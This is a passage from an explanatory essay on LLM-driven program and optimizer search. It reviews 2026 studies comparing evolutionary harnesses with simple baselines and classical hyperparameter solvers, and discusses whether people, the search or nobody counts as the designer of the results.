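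In another test, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each produced a new best score in a run and submitted each one ten more times. The new programs almost always ran but were almost never identical to the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. The researchers conclude that the same prompt broadly reproduces the gain, but the 76% is a share of the whole score, not of the gain. If a parent program scored 0.80 and its child 0.85, a replay at 76% of the child's score would get about 0.65, which is below the parent. Many of the new best programs may have been lucky samples that the search kept.

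FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, also needed repeated attempts to produce its best-known result, an unusually large cap set (a set of grid points in which no three lie on a line). According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 4 of 140 independent runs found it. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a one-in-four chance of finding it.

### The same loop with 15 models

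The choice of language model affects the result even when the search procedure is the same. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models in an identical loop on eight tasks, such as planning a short route through 60 cities and writing rules for packing items into bins, and the results differed widely. Models that did better without any search usually finished higher, but models with nearly equal scores without search sometimes finished far apart.

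How unusual a model's proposals were did not predict its final score. Models whose runs set new best scores more often finished higher, but this link is partly automatic, since a run that improves more often usually ends higher. A more useful measure is how often a proposal beat the candidates in its prompt. A model one standard deviation better on this measure finished about half a standard deviation higher, and once the analysis included this measure, the size of the edits no longer predicted the final score.

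The good proposers thus made many small, reliable improvements, which is fair evidence that their proposals are partly directed, at least near a solution that already works. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had a model that was worse at refining write some of the proposals. Results got steadily worse on routing and bin packing, and less clearly so on prompt writing. They acknowledge that swapping the model changes more than its skill at refining. All 15 models also date from 2025 or earlier.

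### How much the first candidates decide

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, varied the harness, the software that stores earlier candidates and decides which ones the model sees. They built 12 harnesses from four prompts and three ways of choosing earlier candidates. For comparison, they repeatedly asked the model to improve the same starting solution without showing it any results. Both approaches used the same number of tokens on each of five tasks.

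On every task, several harnesses beat the repeated requests, but which ones did so varied by task. On packing circles into a square, the requests beat most harnesses. Nobody can know in advance which of the 12 harnesses will suit a new task, so the practical gain from using one is smaller than the best harness's lead.

The candidates grew more alike as a run went on, and forcing them to stay different did not reliably help. The median score of the first 15 candidates predicted the best score of the run. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore used part of the budget for independent proposals and started the harness from the best of them. This raised the scores of three established systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, by 2 to 21%. Loops like these refine an initial idea, which comes from the model's knowledge and from selection among samples, but they seldom replace a poor one.

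*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) searched for equations that fit scientific data, and there the loop contributed even less. With the same model and the same number of requests, proposals that built on the best earlier equations did no better on new data than fresh ones. The paper's method instead collects terms from many independent proposals and uses an ordinary statistical procedure to choose the best combination and fit the coefficients. This works because such equations are sums of separate terms. The lines of an optimizer depend on one another, so pooling them would be much harder.

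### Against plain baselines

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Lange, who developed ShinkaEvolve, helped with its runs. One baseline asks a model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The other also shows the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran, whatever their scores. With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sampling with random examples did so on six, though ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. On the problem of how many spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, the best of the three methods reached 438, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593, but AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

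Changing the problem had a larger effect than changing the search. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known value of a bound in mathematical analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it was easier to optimize and covered more functions. On the new version, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

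The prompt may matter too. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, a suggestion to use circles of different sizes, and the name of a software library with suitable solvers. All three runs with that prompt reached the published result, compared with one of three with a bare prompt. This is weak evidence, because if the hints had no effect, four successes in six runs would still split this way about one time in five.

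Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, made a similar comparison on real training, using Karpathy's autoresearch script. They extracted the 14 settings that the script defines as named constants, such as learning rates, batch size and network depth, and gave each method three 24-hour runs on one GPU. Two of the methods, TPE and CMA-ES, are standard numerical solvers. TPE estimates which values are more common among good trials than among bad ones. CMA-ES draws trials from a bell-shaped distribution over settings, which it moves and reshapes towards the better ones. The table gives the average best score in bits per byte, where lower is better.

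| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.991 |
| Small language model (Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights) choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random choice of the 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Same small model, editing the code freely | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES on the 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing the code freely | 0.9770 |
| TPE on the 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES, with Opus 4.6 able to override it in 30% of trials | 0.9739 |

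Ferreira and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 still falls short of TPE, but the gap is a tenth of the variation between runs, so the two are tied. A tie is odd for an agent that could change anything. Either most of the available gain came from tuning, or the agent seldom found a new rule that helped within a five-minute run.

The small model also learned little from failures. In two methods where it guided the choice of settings, 48% and 61% of the trials ran out of memory, although its prompt listed every earlier failure. The rate was 56% for random choice, 11% for TPE and only 5% for Opus 4.6 when it edited code. The best result in the table came from combining Opus with CMA-ES, so the language model's knowledge probably helped beyond what the solver's statistics provided.

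### One optimizer with two sets of constants

*A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (Gallego, 2026) separates writing a program from tuning its numbers. The language model writes the program with the numbers left blank and gives a range and a best guess for each blank. CMA-ES then tries about 100 settings, and the program gets the score of the best setting.

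In one experiment, GLM-5.2 had to write an optimizer for a two-variable function it could not see. The function was Rosenbrock's, whose minimum lies in a long curved valley. The model proposed three textbook methods, which were momentum with a look-ahead step, a learning rate that warms up and then declines, and gradient clipping. With the model's constants, the optimizer stalled at a loss of 1.51. CMA-ES raised the learning rate from 0.05 to 6.0 and lowered the clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.0114, and the loss fell to 0.000002.

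If momentum and the schedule are left out, a gradient of length 0.2 used to be under the clipping limit and gave a step of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. With the new constants, clipping shortens it to 0.0114, and the step is 6.0 × 0.0114 = 0.068. For a gradient of length 2, the old step was 0.05 and the new one is again 0.068. Clipping used to be a safeguard against rare large gradients, but in the tuned version it acts on nearly every gradient and makes all steps about equally long, so the rule resembles Lion more than ordinary momentum. The model could produce the parts, but its guesses show that it did not predict how they would work. The division between structure and constants is also less clean than the experiment suggests, since changing two numbers turned one method into another.

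This example is one of three proposals, and the best of them after tuning reached a far lower loss, about $10^{-12}$. So did CMA-ES applied directly to the function, without a language model. The language model's structure mattered more on Rastrigin's function, which has many local minima. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed an optimizer that jumps to a random nearby point every few dozen steps. With its original constants it was the worst of three proposals, with a loss of 39.6. After tuning it was the best, at 1.57, while CMA-ES alone reached 9.95. A search that scores each proposal with its original constants would have discarded it. The comparison with CMA-ES favors the tuned optimizer because its 100 trials of 1,000 steps use about 100,000 gradients, against 2,000 function evaluations for CMA-ES. Gallego also tuned and scored the optimizers on the same function.

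The best case for aimed proposals comes from a different task, sampling from a distribution shaped like a curved ridge. The prompt described how the distribution arises but withheld its curvature. Three language models each wrote a change of variables that straightens the ridge, a method Gallego classes as outside the textbook repertoire. Anyone who knows that one variable is a multiple of the square of another, plus noise, can derive this change, so the models probably deduced it from the aim rather than recalling it. In the published code, the solver set the curvature to 0.937, close to the true value of 1.0. The model had guessed 1.0, but that is also the natural default.

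### Changing the score and asking why

These results do not settle who or what the designer is. People may be the designers, using the search as a tool. The search may itself pursue a goal. Or selection may yield good designs that nothing in the process understood. Two imagined changes help compare these views.

Suppose a team repeats the search that led to Lion and considers two changes to it. The first is to subtract 0.3 points of accuracy for each running average a program stores. Without this penalty, program A, which reaches 76.0% with two stored averages, beats program B, which reaches 75.8% with one. With the penalty, B wins by 75.5 to 75.4. The second change is to ask why each proposed edit should work. The effect of each change depends on the source of the proposals.

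| Source of proposals | After the score changes | Asked why an edit should work |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation, as in Lion's search | the same kinds of edit, but different ones survive | no answer |
| Numerical solver | the same first trials, then a shift as scores come in | a record of which settings scored well |
| Language model that reads the new score | possibly programs with one average at once | a reason, which may have had no part in the edit |
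| Engineer | programs with one average at once, or an objection to the new score | a reason that the engineer can defend and test |

### People as the designers

The people who set the task decide what counts as better and which candidates the search can reach. The best evidence that these decisions matter most comes from experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, in which a better formulation helped every method and the choice of method made little difference. In the imagined case, the search gave a different result because the team changed the score, and only the team can explain why memory should count.

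One objection to this view is that nobody on the team had program B in mind. A client who gives an architect a budget and a number of rooms has not designed the house. Defenders can answer that an engineer who lets a solver find the thinnest safe beam has still designed the bridge. That is convincing for constants, such as the 14 settings in the autoresearch experiment, because a person listed them and set their ranges. It is much less convincing for Lion's two averages, an arrangement that no one had listed as an option. For language models, defenders can add that people invented most of the parts the models recall, such as momentum, clipping and warm-up. Engineers also build with other people's inventions, though, and they count as designers when they choose the combination. The view is right about where the aim comes from, but it leaves much of the design's content unexplained.

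### A search with a goal

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent causally as, roughly, a system that would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. In an outer loop, the actions are the choices of programs, and the score is the only effect that reaches the loop. Changing the score therefore comes close to the definition's test, and the imagined search passes it by delivering B instead of A. Real searches show the same pattern. AutoML-Zero's programs, for example, added noise to their inputs only when training data were scarce. By this definition the search has a goal, but Lion, the product of a search, does not, because it keeps taking the same kind of step whatever the step does to the model.

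The test may be too easy to pass. A script that tries a fixed list of 100 programs and returns the best would also return a different one if the score changed, and few people would call it a designer. A defender of the test can reply that the ability comes in degrees. The script can adapt only within its list, random mutation can reach programs that no one wrote down, and a language model can respond to changes that someone describes in words. This is reasonable, but it means that passing the test is not enough for design. A stricter test would be whether the proposals change before any new results come in. Random mutation fails it. Language models may pass, and researchers could check this with the replay software of Pelleriti and colleagues, which can resubmit a saved prompt with an altered description of the score.

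The loop also does not respond to some changes that matter to the people who run it. During meta-overfitting, for example, the search continues as before, and only the team can decide to test on something larger. So the system that can adapt to the widest range of changes is the search together with the people around it, which brings this view closer to the one that credits people.

### Good designs that nobody understood

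The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses "competence without comprehension" to describe abilities that work well even though their possessor does not know why. Natural selection is his main example of a process that produces them. The search that found Lion fits this description, since random mutation produced a useful rule before anyone could explain it.

In one of Gallego's experiments, the language model wrote a rule and the solver, CMA-ES, set its threshold. A team of agents in a simulated game divides its time between picking apples and cleaning a river, and the apples die off once pollution passes 0.30. Neither the model nor the solver had this number. The model's rule sends more agents to clean when pollution crosses an upper threshold, which CMA-ES set to 0.299, just below the hidden limit. The team's total welfare rose from 1.131 to 1.328. If Gallego had moved the limit, the solver would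 presumably have moved the threshold. The solver used only scores to choose the threshold, and neither it nor the model needed to know why 0.299 worked.

One objection is that such designs are brittle. A threshold 0.001 from the limit leaves almost no room for error, and an engineer who knew about the limit would have kept a margin. Theorists may explain the design later, as they did with Lion's box constraint, and people can then add a margin. Until they do, the design is safe only in conditions like those of the search.

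Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent with goals from treating natural selection as one, and he is more doubtful about the latter. Selection only filters what has already appeared, whereas an organism can adjust its behavior as circumstances change. This counts against crediting Lion's search with a goal, and the optimizer it produced is simpler than any organism. But an outer loop differs from natural selection in having an explicit score that people wrote, and a program's score does not depend on its rivals. Natural selection has no fixed score, and how well an animal does depends on what the others around it are doing. It therefore makes more sense to say that an outer loop maximizes something than that evolution does, even if nothing in the loop looks ahead.

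The view fits language models less well, because they have relevant knowledge. They know that clipping stabilizes training and that restarts help when there are many local minima. But GLM-5.2 did not know that its optimizer would work only with a clipping limit about 90 times lower than its guess. This partial comprehension is enough to choose promising parts but not to predict how they behave together.

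### Whether the stated reasons guided the edit

GPT-4's explanations of its preference losses sometimes described things the code did not do, so a model's stated reason for an edit may not have guided that edit.

People also give reasons that they thought of afterwards, so it would be unfair to dismiss a model's reasons on this ground alone. With people, one can usually ask follow-up questions and see whether the next design changes accordingly. With a language model that writes its reason before the code, a researcher can replace the reason with a different one and see whether the edit changes. If the model adds clipping whether the stated problem is unstable gradients or overfitting, the reason did not affect the edit. If the edit changes to match the new reason, the reason was at least part of its cause.

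A model's reason for an edit can influence the edit and still be wrong about the training run. To test this, a researcher could give the model 20 edits it did not write, half of which had raised the score, and ask it which ones did. A model that was guessing would get 16 or more right about six times in a thousand. The edits would have to be too recent for the model to have read about their results.

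The feedback the model receives also matters. *The Little Scientist* (2026) contrasts evolutionary loops, which return only a score, with a search in which the model forms hypotheses and receives diagnostic results that test them. If a model adds clipping to stabilize training, the score can show that the loss fell but not whether training became more stable, so an edit can succeed while the reason given for it is wrong and goes uncorrected. However, each step in the hypothesis-driven search has to wait for the previous results, whereas an evolutionary loop can test hundreds of candidates at the same time. When training runs take hours, this is a strong practical reason to use an evolutionary loop, even though it doesn't explain why an edit worked.
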